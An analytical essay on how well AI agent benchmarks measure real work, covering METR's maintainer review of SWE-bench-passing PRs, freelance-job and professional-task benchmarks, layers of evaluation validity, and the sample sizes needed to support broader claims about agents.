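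METR staff then reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could go into the project unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had faulty or missing documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the developers had needed for an average task. The work might therefore keep most of its value, but someone who knows the project has to find and fix the faults.

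The sample was tiny and the reviewers didn't belong to the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a stronger test. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four active maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, mostly chosen because they had already passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

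The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been accepted the first time, so review is evidently a noisy verifier too. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 35 points below the models' test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

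Maintainers rejected some of these changes for poor style, and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. Although Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on a similar number of the 95 tasks (60, 61 and 63), maintainers judged GPT-5's code substantially worse than that of the two Claude models.

The study also provides weak evidence that real usefulness grows more slowly than test scores, but not enough to support a claim about pace. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

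METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. This is the study's most important limit for a claim about iterative problem solving. A more informative version would return each review to the agent and record how many rounds and how much of the maintainer's time it needed before the change was fit to merge. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models might do considerably better.

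Agents have also attempted complete paid jobs. The Remote Labor Index uses about a hundred or more projects from Upwork, a freelancing website, many involving images, video or other media. Human graders see the customer's instructions, the work the customer accepted and the agent's version, and decide whether that version would probably have satisfied the customer. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, reported that models were still far from saturating it and that many failures were obvious at a glance, such as an unrecognisable blob produced in response to a request to draw the Superman logo.

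In the same discussion, Burnham described GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, as close to saturated. Both GDPval and the freelance-project benchmark use human graders and tasks based on paid work. But GDPval tasks come with the necessary documents and usually require a written document, while the freelance projects require much more varied products. Neither result can settle whether agents can do "real work", because the category is too broad.

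### Evaluation layers that nobody has checked

The comparison with maintainers tests one part of an evaluation, the rule that decides what counts as success. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argued in August that an agent score depends on three layers, and that errors in them compound. The tasks have to represent the intended ability, any simulated users have to behave like real ones, and the grader has to judge the results correctly. Caban gives each layer a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

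V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

If the layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains.

Caban applied this model to four well-known benchmarks and could not complete the calculation for any of them. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each use a fixed rule to decide success, so there is no second grader whose disagreement would reveal a mistake. Such a rule can make the same mistake every time. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." WebArena uses a language model to judge some answers, but nobody has published a comparison of its judgments with human ones.

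Simulated users matter most in benchmarks where feedback comes through conversation. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Testing with them overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulation errors were larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

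Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction is important when one result is much more common than the other. If two graders each pass a random 5% of attempts without looking at them, they will still agree on 90.5% of the attempts. The share of papers without such a measure isn't an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure.

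The formula is less convincing than the rest of the argument. Caban calls it a heuristic, not a theorem, and its inputs measure different things. The figure for τ-bench's shopping tasks comes from the impossible requests in its airline section. The figure for SWE-bench comes from how much a leaderboard changed under stricter tests, which reflects grading and rankings rather than whether the tasks are representative. Some errors also raise scores, as the impossible requests do, while others, such as OSWorld's broken websites, lower them. Multiplying an agent's score by such a figure is therefore not a sound way to find its true ability.

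The three layers are still useful as a list of things to check. For SWE-bench Verified, METR's maintainers supply some of the missing evidence about grading. They rejected many changes that had passed the tests. They also looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. At least in these three projects, then, the tests were much more likely to accept work that maintainers would reject than the reverse.

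### Guiding research and certifying readiness

How much these gaps matter depends on the decision the benchmark informs. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark to guide research and using it to certify that a system is ready. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method helped needs the benchmark to rank two models correctly. A hospital or regulator needs to know whether the system is good enough, which requires the score itself to be meaningful.

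Koyejo's main example comes from image recognition. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that had ranked highest on the old test still ranked highest on the new one. The old scores were a very good guide to which model was better, even though they predicted accuracy on new pictures poorly.

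Who a mistake harms also depends on how the score is used. A research team that trusts a misleading improvement may waste a training run. If a system passes a readiness test and then fails in use, the harm often falls on people who had no say in the decision. A company can try a product on a small scale first, but a regulator may have to decide before anyone has used it, while developers optimise for the regulator's chosen test.

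There is a good case for using single scores as a guide of this first sort. Kwa and colleagues compared which tasks different models could complete and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. A task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others, so testing a new model on a modest number of well-chosen tasks can show fairly well how it compares with them. Epoch AI's index uses one number per model to predict scores on dozens of benchmarks reasonably well.

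Comparing two models on the same tasks also removes much of the sampling error. Suppose the difference between two models' WeirdML scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across the 17 tasks. The 95% margin for the average difference is then about 5 points, compared with 12 for either model's own average. A lead of 8 points would be fairly good evidence that the leading model is better at such tasks, even though each model's own margin is larger than the lead. This would hold only for the harness used in the test, because another harness can close or reverse such a lead.

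Roig disputes that rankings on standard benchmarks carry over to practical work. In tests of 35 model configurations on KAMI, newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones at routine office tasks, although the newer models generally score higher on standard benchmarks. Roig works for Kamiwaza, the company that produces KAMI, and nearly all the models tested were open models from 2025 or earlier. The finding is still plausible, because a correlation that is strong across all models can be weak among those a buyer would consider.

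The size of this effect is easy to calculate under standard assumptions. Let r be the correlation between a benchmark and success at some job across all models, and let u be the spread of benchmark scores among the shortlisted models as a fraction of the spread among all of them. The correlation on the shortlist is then

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²).

If r is 0.9 and the shortlisted models' scores have a quarter of the full spread, r′ is only 0.46. The same benchmark would very reliably separate a 2023 model from a 2026 model, but would help only modestly in choosing between two models from the same month.

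Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about how much a good benchmark score shows about what else a model can do. Burnham thinks that a model that does well on a benchmark without cheating can do similar tasks, and that designers should pick tasks that matter in themselves. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems is an example, because a mathematician would value each solution whatever it implied about other problems. Adamczewski replies that it is hard to say which tasks count as similar. In 2020, he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA's science questions to affect the economy much more than such models later did. He suspects that long, complicated real work is hard to turn into a benchmark, so designers will keep making the mistake he made. His experience is a good reason to demand direct evidence for claims about real work, but neither of them thinks it justifies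 giving up benchmarks.

### Evidence for a broader claim

The evidence that a claim requires depends on how far it goes beyond the test.

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It will score about the same if tested again | Several runs per task in the same harness, with an interval for the variation between runs |
| It will do as well on similar tasks | New, unpublished tasks from many unrelated families, with an interval that also covers the choice of tasks |
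| It does the same job reliably | pass^k, or many repeated runs of that job |
| It is good at using feedback | A clear gain over the same number of independent attempts, on several kinds of task, with feedback that is sometimes vague, late or wrong |
| It can do real work on its own | Jobs picked at random from an actual workload, judged blind by the people who would have to accept them, with human work for comparison and a record of all the help the agent received |

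The most convincing test of claims about real work would be to use several models' benchmark scores to predict how often each would succeed at a company's jobs, and then have the models attempt those jobs. If the predictions were also accurate for new models and at other companies, there would be some reason to trust the benchmark as a measure of competence. If the scores correctly predicted only how the models ranked, they would still help a buyer choose between models, but not decide whether any was good enough.

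Such a trial needs more jobs than most agent benchmarks contain. If an agent succeeds about 70% of the time, measuring its success rate to within 10 points takes about 80 independent jobs, and measuring it to within 5 takes more than 300. If work is worth automating only when the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, the agent would have to succeed on 149 jobs in a row to establish this with 95% confidence.
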